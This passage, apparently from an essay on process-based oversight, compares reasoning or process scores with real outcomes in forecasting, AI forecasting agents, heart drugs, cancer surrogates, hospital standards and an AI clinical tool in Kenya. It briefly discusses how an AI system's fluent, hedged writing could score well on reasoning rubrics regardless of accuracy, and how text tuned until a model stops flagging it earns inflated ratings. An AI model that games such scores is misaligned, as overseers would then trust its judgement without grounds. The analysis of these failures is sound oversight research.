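With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes reach back about 110 steps, and doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven. With η = 0.7, a million outcomes reach back only 32 steps. Smaller numbers of outcomes are more relevant to tasks where outcomes arrive late or rarely. At η = 0.9, the formula gives about 22 steps for 100 outcomes and none for ten.

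A reliable check partway through helps because a step's effect then has to stay detectable only until the next check. Emadi's example is a 50-stage chip factory with 10,000 test wafers, η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. Final tests can detect effects from about 47 stages back, so one check in the middle is enough to cover the remaining stages.

The two results are compatible. Emadi says the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't cover his processes, because C grows exponentially with the length of the process. The papers also combine steps differently. Jia and colleagues add step rewards, while Emadi is mainly concerned with work in which one bad step ruins the whole. In such work, the average step score can be high even when most results are wrong. A chain of 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be correct, contains 99 correct steps on average but is entirely correct only 37% of the time. Emadi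 examined 50 chains of reasoning by a language model on GSM8K and found that 16% had an average step score of at least 0.8 but a wrong final answer.

Emadi's barrier is also less alarming than it sounds, at least for the steps beyond it. In his model, outcomes reveal little about an early step because the step has little effect on them. At the limit of what a million outcomes can reveal, replacing a bad step with a good one changes the probability of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, provided the quality of the later steps stays the same. If the later steps improve, the effect could be larger. For example, careful experimental design makes little difference while sloppy analysis ruins most studies, but it could make a large difference once the analysis improves. Many small effects can also add up.

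### What written reasons reveal about forecasts

Forecasts are closer than maths problems to the judgements that overseers would like to assess, because nobody can prove the reasoning correct and good reasoning often leads to a wrong answer. The largest study of how forecasters' reasoning relates to their results is *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026). They used data from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants estimated the probability of events such as the resumption of talks with North Korea, and many added a written rationale. The researchers kept the first rationale that each person wrote on each yes-or-no question, provided it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

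They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, but 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

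Since some questions are easier than others, Karvetski and colleagues subtracted each forecast's Brier score from that of the recent crowd, meaning the median forecast of the previous 11 forecasters. If the crowd says 60%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the forecaster is ahead by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. To compare people, they used a different measure, which compares each forecaster's predictions over the life of a question with everyone else's and averages the results over at least ten questions in a season.

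To score the reasoning, Karvetski and colleagues wrote descriptions of 60 patterns, such as using past cases to estimate a probability, oversimplifying, or expressing extreme confidence. They predicted in advance whether each would go with better or worse accuracy. The language model GPT-4o then rated every rationale from 0 to 2 on each pattern, for about $400 in total. A statistical method called LASSO, which gives many of the patterns no weight, combined the ratings into a single score. LASSO learned the weights from forecasts with known results, so the score is calibrated to past outcomes. The researchers then tested it on other forecasts.

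The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. For older methods based on word lists and measures of complexity, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. Of the 36 patterns with a clear relation to forecasters' accuracy, 34 were related in the direction the researchers had predicted.

The score was much better at identifying poor work than the best work, so a very low score is a useful warning. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group was 0.13 worse than the crowd on average, and the third-lowest was 0.04 worse. Above that, accuracy hardly rose, so the difference between a good score and a very good one means little for any single forecast. Among forecasters, accuracy kept rising further up the scale, but the gains were again largest at the bottom.

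### Trusting one judgement, and averaging many

A correlation of 0.19 is small: the score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy among single forecasts. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the higher-scored of two random forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.51, the higher-scored of two forecasters would be more accurate about 67% of the time. A score like this would give an owner very little help in choosing between two recommendations from an AI adviser.

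Part of the reason is luck. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event that really has a 10% chance will still receive a terrible Brier score one time in ten. Averaging removes much of this noise. Suppose that a share s of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts comes from lasting differences in skill and the rest is luck, and that each forecaster's reasoning always gets the same score, which has a correlation of c with skill. The correlation between the score and average accuracy over k forecasts is then

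c × √( s / (s + (1 − s)/k) )

With the invented values s = 0.1 and c = 0.6, the correlation is 0.19 for one forecast, 0.44 for an average of ten and 0.51 for an average of 25. It can never exceed 0.6. The score has not become any better at judging reasoning. The accuracy it has to predict has become less noisy. (The real figures also differ because the measure for forecasters gives credit for updating a forecast in time, and because the patterns have different weights.)

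The higher figure is therefore useful for comparing forecasters, which is a version of the across-systems claim, but much less useful for judging a single decision. Even the 0.19 does not fully support the within-system claim, because it pools forecasts by thousands of people. In a season-by-season analysis, the accuracy of single forecasts had a correlation of 0.11 with the forecaster's average score alone and 0.16 with the score of the rationale itself, so some of the relation reflects who wrote the rationale.

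A track record, where one exists, still predicts accuracy better than the reasoning score does. Forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the reasoning score. The score is useful mainly for people without a record, because it needs only a written explanation.

### Human ratings and the pull of length

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. In a later experiment, with questions that resolved in summer 2025, people rated how helpful each rationale was. Karvetski and colleagues compared both sets of ratings with their own score.

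| Correlation with accuracy | Reasoning score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 experiment, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Human ratings were weaker in three of the four comparisons, but the gap between 0.50 and 0.40 is based on only 141 forecasters and could be chance. In the 2025 experiment, people judged single forecasts slightly better than the score did. The tournament comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4o saw each forecast's probability and rationale, while the human raters saw only the rationale. The raters therefore couldn't judge whether the forecast and the rationale agreed, which was one of the most heavily weighted patterns.

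The influence of length is harder to explain away. In the tournament, the square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its human rating and essentially not at all with the accuracy of the forecast. Length was also the strongest single predictor of the ratings in the 2025 experiment. Raters did recognise many of the right features. They liked concrete facts, which went with higher accuracy, and disliked gut feeling, which went with lower accuracy. But they gave far too much weight to length and almost none to extreme confidence, which was one of the clearest signs of a bad forecast. An overseer who approves plans because they are long and look factual would be making the same mistake. The raters also often disagreed with one another.

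The 2025 experiment also answers the worry that GPT-4o might have given better marks to reasons that pointed the right way because its training data included the outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 events. That data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included the 2025 results. The weights from the old tournament still worked almost as well on the new questions, even though the forecasters were different and gave ranges of values instead of probabilities.

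None of this shows that better-scored reasoning causes better forecasts. Skilled people may both reason more carefully and know more about the subject. The closest thing to experimental evidence comes from the original tournament, which gave a course in probability to randomly chosen forecasters. The course raised their scores for statistical reasoning and for the use of facts, but this doesn't show whether the same change in reasoning makes forecasts more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues call for an experiment that measures both reasoning and accuracy.

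### Better-documented reasoning with worse answers

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a change in how forecasters reason, though it uses AI agents instead of people. Each agent gets a question about an event that has already been decided, a simulated date before the decision, and a collection of articles with everything after that date removed. The main comparison uses 120 of the benchmark's 345 questions and leaves out any that a model might have known about from its training data.

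They report three scores and deliberately keep them separate. Outcome quality covers whether the answer was right, the Brier score and a similar measure. Evidence quality is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in a set of relevant articles compiled after the event. Reasoning quality applies to agents that draw a causal graph, a diagram of the events they expect to lead to the result. Once the answer is known, another AI agent builds a reference graph of the events that led to it. The score is the share of the five most important events in the reference graph that the forecasting agent also listed, with similar wording and a date within a week.

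Without tools, six models averaged 58.7% correct answers. Searching the articles raised this to 68.8%. When the agents could search and also had to build a causal graph, accuracy was 64.4%, and it was lower than with search alone for all six models. These graphs contained 9.8% of the key events, about twice the 4.9% in graphs that the models drew without searching. So the combination of searching and drawing graphs recovered more of the events that mattered, but the agents would have given more correct answers by searching and leaving the graphs out. (Agents that only searched drew no graph, so nobody can say how many key events they took into account.)

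Among the agents that did both, correct forecasts contained more key events and relied on more relevant sources than incorrect ones. This comparison supports the within-system claim but not the intervention claim, so it does not by itself show that agents should build causal graphs. One likely explanation for the pattern is that more information improves both scores. When Chi and colleagues moved the simulated date to the day before the result, the share of key events rose to 14.4% and accuracy to 74.7%. The reference graphs probably contribute too, because their builder knew the answer and an agent leaning towards that answer is more likely to list events that lead to it.

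### From answered questions to open ones

To use any of these scores on a question without an answer, an overseer has to assume that

P(success | score, answer known) = P(success | score, no answer yet)

A given score must correspond to the same chance of success whether or not the result is known. This closely resembles Prentice's main condition, with the availability of an answer replacing the treatment. The requirement can fail in several ways.

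Questions that are answered quickly may differ in kind from those that are not. Tournament organisers choose events that will clearly happen or not within months, and for such events it helps to look up how often similar things happened before. For the effects of a technology that does not exist yet, there may be no similar cases, and a forecaster who cites some anyway could get a high score for a misleading comparison. (Whether a good record on short-range forecasts predicts accuracy on long-range ones is a separate problem.) The success of the old weights on the 2025 questions is evidence that such a score can transfer, but only to other forecasts that people could soon check.

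Good reasoning may also lead to good results less reliably than it does in mathematics, as is the case for a product launch. A high reasoning score then predicts success less well, even if it measures the reasoning just as accurately.

The link between reasoning scores and accuracy also depends on who wrote the reasons. Karvetski and colleagues scored people who had no reason to tailor their writing to GPT-4o, and the weights in the score reflect those people's habits. An AI system writes fluent, factual and carefully hedged text whether or not it knows the subject, so the features that separated good forecasters from bad ones may appear in everything it writes, even before anyone trains it on the score. An overseer can partly test for this by having the system answer questions that will resolve soon, scoring its reasons, and checking whether higher scores still go with more accurate answers.

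Finally, the most encouraging correlation, 0.51, is for averages over ten or more forecasts by the same person. Someone deciding whether to fund a single research proposal or adopt a thirty-year policy has only one judgement to assess. If the adviser has reasoned well on many other questions, that may be a sensible reason to listen to them. But for the plan itself, the relevant correlation is about 0.19, even if the findings carry over perfectly.

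## What happened when medicine relied on early markers and standards of care?

Doctors also have to judge treatment before they know how the patient will fare. They can look at a surrogate endpoint, such as a smaller tumour, or check whether the clinician followed the standard of care, for instance by giving aspirin after a heart attack. The second check is process-based oversight of people. Researchers have compared both kinds of evidence with what later happened to patients, in one case only after hundreds of thousands of people had taken the drugs being studied.

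### Heart-rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with many premature heartbeats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. They had drugs that suppressed premature beats, and concluded that these drugs should prevent sudden deaths. In the US National Institutes of Health's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer, then a deputy director of the agency, recalls that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this reasoning. Many thought a placebo trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked.

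US regulators had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that the two had also become very popular for suppressing benign premature beats. Their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the study drugs while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), one of the drugs suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. The investigators then randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. So treatment had already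 improved the marker in everyone being compared. After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, and cardiac arrests survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs but kept testing a third, moricizine. They stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

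CAST is a real case of the surrogate paradox. Doctors watching for side effects would have found the harm hard to notice without counting deaths, because non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were about as common with encainide and flecainide as with the placebo.

Comparing patients with one another would have been misleading. Those whose premature beats were easy to suppress later had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose beats were hard to suppress, and most of that gap remained after adjustment for age, earlier heart disease and other differences. A cardiologist who noticed this pattern would naturally have credited the drug, though the response was probably just a sign of a healthier heart. The within-system claim was true, since both the premature beats and the response to treatment predicted who would die, but the intervention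 claim, that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths, was false.

Judging drugs by their effect on premature beats could also make a good treatment look useless. Maloney points out that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to premature beats.

CAST studied people who had recently had a heart attack, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since applied the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Evidence of harm in one group of patients needs as much checking as evidence of benefit before doctors apply it to another group.

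### A marker that held up

After colon cancer surgery, many patients get drugs to kill any remaining cancer cells. Researchers can measure how long patients stay alive and free of cancer (disease-free survival) years before they know how long patients live overall. Analyses of individual patients' data from many trials found that disease-free survival was a good surrogate for overall survival in this setting. Buyse and colleagues count this among the successes of the search for surrogates. Similar markers were also good surrogates after surgery for stomach cancer, melanoma and one type of breast cancer.

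Disease-free survival did better than premature heartbeats as a marker for two reasons. Colon cancer usually kills by returning, so a treatment that prevents relapse blocks the main route to death. Disease-free survival also counts deaths from any cause. If a drug prevented relapses but poisoned the heart, this marker would include the resulting deaths, while a recording of heartbeats would not.

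Disease-free survival and overall survival also agree more because both count deaths. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, an analysis of 15,071 lung cancer patients in 60 trials, reports a squared correlation of 0.83 between the two measures among individual patients who had chemotherapy after surgery. Some of that correlation comes from patients who died without a relapse, for whom the two measures are identical. It is also a correlation across individual patients, and CAST showed that such correlations can reveal little about the effects of treatment.

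### How well tumour measurements predict survival

For cancers that have spread, oncologists have mostly relied on two other markers. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In *Objective response rate and progression-free survival as surrogates for overall survival*, Shahnam, Hitchen and colleagues (2023) examined 675 large randomised trials in solid tumours, with 350,112 patients. For each trial, they compared the treatment's effect on the markers with its effect on how long patients lived.

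The trial-level R² was only 0.10 for the response rate and 0.38 for progression-free survival. The two markers were also only weakly correlated with each other (R² = 0.33).

Results varied widely around these averages. For progression-free survival, R² was 0.72 in melanoma and 0.70 in pancreatic cancer, and it was higher for chemotherapy (0.56) than for targeted drugs (0.40). Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020) collected 63 studies of tumour response, covering 20 types of cancer, in *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*. The strength of the link with survival varied widely, even within single studies, and they found no clear pattern by cancer type, which makes it hard to apply a validation from one cancer to a related one.

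Some of the weakness must be measurement noise, as in Schultzberg's main example, but there are also medical reasons to expect a weak link. Patients whose cancer grows usually move on to other drugs, which can even out survival between the two groups, and a toxic treatment can shrink tumours yet shorten lives. Progression-free survival counts deaths, as disease-free survival does, so including deaths is evidently not enough to make a marker reliable.

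### What later trials found for drugs approved on a marker

Regulators have to make decisions years before the survival results arrive. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions with few alternatives. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* explains that the FDA can approve a drug for its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit", on condition that the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. Cancer drugs made up more than 80% of these approvals between 2010 and 2020.

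Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed up all 90 cancer uses that the FDA approved this way from 2012 to 2020. By late 2024, 27 had shown a survival benefit, 30 had shown none, and the effect of the other 33 on survival was unknown. Of the 57 uses with a known result, a little under half helped patients live longer. Companies had withdrawn 16 of the 90.

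Counting patients instead of drugs gives a similar share. About 179,000 people in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received one of these drugs during the period of early access, and 45% of them took it for a use with a survival benefit. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave those patients about 76,000 more years of life. Three uses, one in melanoma and two in lung cancer, accounted for more than two-thirds of that gain. The drugs approved on the marker therefore included a few very good ones and many that did little for survival, and the FDA could not use the marker to tell them apart.

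Patients care about more than survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examines 102 confirmatory trials for drugs approved between 1992 and 2022. A third of them found a survival benefit. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement. A European scale that combines several kinds of benefit could be applied to 98 of the trials, and 46 of those got a high rating. A trial can also miss a real survival benefit, for instance when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows.

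Confirmatory trials have often failed to show whether a drug helps patients. Naci and colleagues cite earlier findings that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again in their confirmatory trials. In those cases, the FDA was checking one marker against another, or against the same marker measured more carefully. Of the cancer uses whose benefit the FDA had declared verified by 2017, only 20% had improved survival.

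Other trials finish late. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, published in April 2026, 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting verification had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials. Companies had withdrawn 31 cancer uses by the end of August 2025. The FDA had approved 23 of those based on trials with no comparison group, and they stayed on the market for five years on average and ten at most. In the original trials of these 23, the share of patients whose tumours shrank ranged from 11% to 66%, so even a high response rate did not guarantee that a use would stay approved.

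Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug that fails its trial. An AI developer that wants to act on a process score while waiting for outcomes could copy this arrangement. The history suggests starting the outcome check before relying on the score, because companies have less reason to finish a trial quickly once they can sell the drug.

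### Hospitals that follow the standards, and their death rates

A tumour scan shows an early result, while process-based oversight is closer to asking whether the doctor did the right things. Medicine has long judged care that way too. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), Avedis Donabedian set out three ways to judge care. Structure is what a hospital has, such as its staff, equipment and organisation, process is what clinicians do for the patient, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. Donabedian saw that outcomes depend on much besides care and may take a long time to appear. He thought that judgements of process were less final but might better show whether clinicians were practising medicine properly.

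Hospitals later began to publish process scores, which let researchers test directly whether higher scores went with fewer deaths. *Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2006), by Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues, compared scores and death rates at 962 American hospitals. The scores recorded how often each hospital gave eligible heart-attack patients the recommended care: aspirin and beta blockers on arrival and at discharge, a heart drug called an ACE inhibitor, advice on giving up smoking, and prompt treatment to reopen the blocked artery. The death rates covered the first 30 days and were adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival. Together, the process measures explained 6% of the variation in death rates between hospitals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24.

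Later that year, Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow reported a similar comparison of 3,657 hospitals. Hospitals at the 75th percentile of the heart-attack scores had a 30-day death rate about 0.6 percentage points lower than those at the 25th percentile. After a year, the gap was 1.2 points. The differences were smaller for heart failure.

Randomised trials had already shown that aspirin and beta blockers save lives after a heart attack, which is why the standards included them. A standard can be correct and still be a poor guide to which hospital has fewer deaths, for several reasons.

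Hospitals did not differ enough in how often they gave the drugs. Suppose a treatment cuts a patient's risk of dying from 16% to 13%. A hospital that gives it to 95% of patients will have a death rate of 13.15%, and one that gives it to 85% will have a rate of 13.45%. The two rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, even though the treatment is very valuable and the score is perfectly accurate. If other factors make death rates vary by several points, the score will explain almost none of the variation.

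The measures left out most of what a hospital does, including how skilfully the cardiologists worked, how quickly nurses noticed a patient getting worse, and how well staff treated complications. They also left out patients who were not eligible for the drugs, even though those patients still counted towards the death rate.

Some measures could not have affected the outcome by the time it was recorded. A prescription at discharge cannot prevent a death in hospital, and the benefits of giving up smoking build up over years. The wider gap after a year in Werner and Bradlow's data fits this explanation, although better hospitals may also have had patients with better care at home.

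Finally, a single hospital has few enough deaths for chance to affect its death rate, and adjustments for how ill patients were on arrival are never complete. Both problems reduce the share of the variation in death rates that any score can explain.

Premature beats predicted which patients would die, but suppressing them in CAST killed people. The hospital adherence scores were close to the reverse, because they barely predicted which hospitals would have more deaths even though giving the drugs saved lives. In both cases, a randomised trial of the treatment change settled whether to make it. A weak correlation between an item in a process rubric and outcomes across systems is therefore not by itself a reason to drop the item. If nearly every system already passes the item, the correlation will be low however much the item matters.

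### AI Consult: fewer errors in the record

Two recent studies in Kenya examined an AI system's step-by-step feedback, doctors' ratings of care, and patient outcomes. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, advises these officers, who make every decision. Whenever an officer finishes a field in the patient's electronic record, such as the notes or the diagnosis, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow is advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

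The colours are a process score. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, and for the other half it ran silently. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 visits and rated the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment on a five-point scale. The two lowest ratings counted as an error.

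The share of visits with an error, by the last colour the tool gave, was:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

So the tool's colours tracked the physicians' judgement of the history, diagnosis and treatment, and told nothing about whether the tests were right.

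At first, officers with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as officers without it. Penda then coached them, appointed a champion in each clinic and told each officer how they ranked on unresolved warnings. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell from between 35% and 40% to about 20%. In the seven weeks after the coaching began, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking than officers without it, 10% fewer in tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

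The physicians rated the records, though, without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Their biggest improvement was in history-taking, where raters can easily mistake a fuller note for a fuller examination. Length misled raters of forecasts in the same way. But the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions among officers with the tool, which longer notes don't readily explain.

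The physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. Pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind would tend to make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the visits. The models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, but their ratings showed a larger benefit from the tool. Treatment errors fell by 19% according to one model and 22% according to the other, compared with 13% according to physicians. One explanation Korom and colleagues offer is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Officers with the tool had spent weeks revising their records until a language model stopped flagging problems, so other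 language models might well rate those records highly.

Patients reported much less of a difference. Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit, but about 60% did not respond. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could easily be chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. They were less likely to do so when a physician judged that the officer had prescribed inappropriate medicine (7.9%, against 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

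### AI Consult: the randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in 16 Penda clinics that tested whether patients fared better with the tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians, also unaware of who had the tool, decided which reports counted as treatment failures.

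A review of 2,000 records again favoured the tool. Its users had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

Those raw percentages are slightly worse for the tool, but the trial's main analysis favours it. The reason may be that the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw an officer without it; at another, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw an officer without it. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison is unfair. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore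 compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or slight harm.

The tool changed what officers wrote more than what they did. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, and officers without it gave them to 79%. There was no clear difference in the use of malaria drugs or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition, but some of these patient groups were small, so the trial could have missed moderate changes. Officers with the tool did spend about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which was more than the four cents the model cost to run.

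The six physicians examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. So the trial measured the effect of giving clinicians access to the tool, which is smaller than the effect would be if they acted on every sound warning.

### Why better-rated care did not show up in patients' results

The trial was too small for the effect that anyone should have expected. With n patients in each group and a failure rate of p, the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is roughly

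2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p = 0.021 and n = 4,670, this comes to 0.83 percentage points. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this with a factor of 1.5, which raises the detectable difference by √1.5, to about 1.0 point. That matches their own plan, which was to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

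A fall that large was never likely. Even if every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, preventing 13% of those errors, as the tool did in the first study, would reduce failures by only 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. This assumes that the prevented errors were as dangerous as the rest. The difference would be a quarter of what the trial could reliably detect. The lack of a significant result is therefore almost no evidence against a link between errors and failures, and no evidence for one. The better ratings are not evidence for the link either, because the question is whether ratings predict outcomes.

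Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Separate evidence suggests that the link between treatment errors and patient outcomes is weak, at least over a week or two. The error reductions in the first study imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients whom Penda reached were not feeling better eight days later. Even if every one of those patients had experienced an error, more than 90% of the errors would have made no difference that the patient noticed by then.

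This is probably mainly because most illness in primary care is mild. Alastair Denniston, another author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may change their results very little. An officer who gives antibiotics for a cold has made an error, but the patient recovers anyway. The same error rate would presumably do much more harm in an intensive care unit. So even if Agweyu and colleagues had precisely measured the link between errors and outcomes in these clinics, it would not have transferred to seriously ill patients.

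Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so its existing standards may also have left less room for improvement. Officers with and without the tool also worked side by side and could pick up habits from each other.

A 14-day follow-up also misses some of the most important benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. His heart was beating fast, and a yellow warning prompted Njeri to check it. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the warning, Njeri would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. If the cold had cleared up within two weeks, his case would probably have counted as a success in the trial.

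Two weeks can reveal little about a treatment's benefit, even when the treatment is known to work, as it is for high blood pressure. In one large trial of older people, doctors had to treat about 120 patients for a year to prevent one stroke or case of heart disease. In the AI Consult trial, 59 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. At the same rate of benefit, treating all 59 for 14 days would prevent about one-fiftieth of an event.

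## Can early results stand in for results that are years away?

Economists who want to judge schooling and job training by what people earn many years later also face long delays. One of their methods is to combine several early results into a forecast of the late one, and researchers have compared such forecasts with what happened up to 20 years later. A process score could be one of those early results.

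### How the surrogate index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method that needs two sets of records. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to have late outcomes. The other is an older dataset with people's early and late outcomes, which need not say who received any treatment. The method has three steps:

1. In the older data, researchers learn to predict the late outcome from several early ones and from background facts such as age and education.
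2. They apply this prediction to everyone in the new experiment. A person's predicted late outcome is that person's surrogate index.
3. They compare the average index of the treated group with that of the untreated group.

Write Y for the late outcome, S for the early outcomes and X for the background facts. In a randomised experiment, the calculation is then:

μ(s, x) = E(Y | S = s, X = x), learned from the older data

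estimated effect = average of μ(S, X) among the treated − average of μ(S, X) among the untreated

Suppose the firm with the AI adviser lets it advise a random half of the sales regions, and the owner wants to know the effect on profit over three years. In older records, each extra order in the first quarter was associated with $40 more profit over three years, and each extra repeat customer with $200 more. If the advised regions average 100 more orders and 10 more repeat customers than the others, the estimated effect is 100 × $40 + 10 × $200 = $6,000 per region.

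Apart from a fair experiment, this calculation relies on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's main condition applied to the whole set of early outcomes, which together must carry the treatment's entire effect on the late outcome. It fails if the adviser won its orders by promising long warranties, because the repair bills will arrive in the second year and the $6,000 estimate will be too high. The second, comparability, requires the prediction from the older data to hold in the new sample. It fails if the older regions sold to shops that kept reordering and the new ones sell to people who buy once. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as requirements that the relation between early and late outcomes stay the same, across treated and untreated people for surrogacy and across datasets for comparability.

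Measuring several early outcomes is usually safer than relying on one. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. An index that also includes time spent on the seller's website would be less misleading than clicks alone.

### How wrong the estimate can be

The two datasets cannot test these assumptions, because neither contains people whose treatment and late outcome are both known. Athey and colleagues instead work out how large the error could be. Let p be the share of people in the experiment who received the treatment, and p(S) the share among people with early outcomes S. Suppose that treated and untreated people with the same early outcomes differ in their average late outcome by at most c. If comparability holds, the true effect then lies within this distance of the estimate (leaving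 out the background facts):

c × E[p(S)(1 − p(S))] / (p(1 − p))

The fraction multiplying c is never more than 1, so the error is never more than c. It is smaller if the treatment changed the early outcomes so much that they nearly reveal who received it. But someone has to choose c by judgement. Without a value for c, the data are consistent with an effect of any size if the late outcome could be any number. If the late outcome is yes-or-no, the possible effects are limited, though their range can be very wide.

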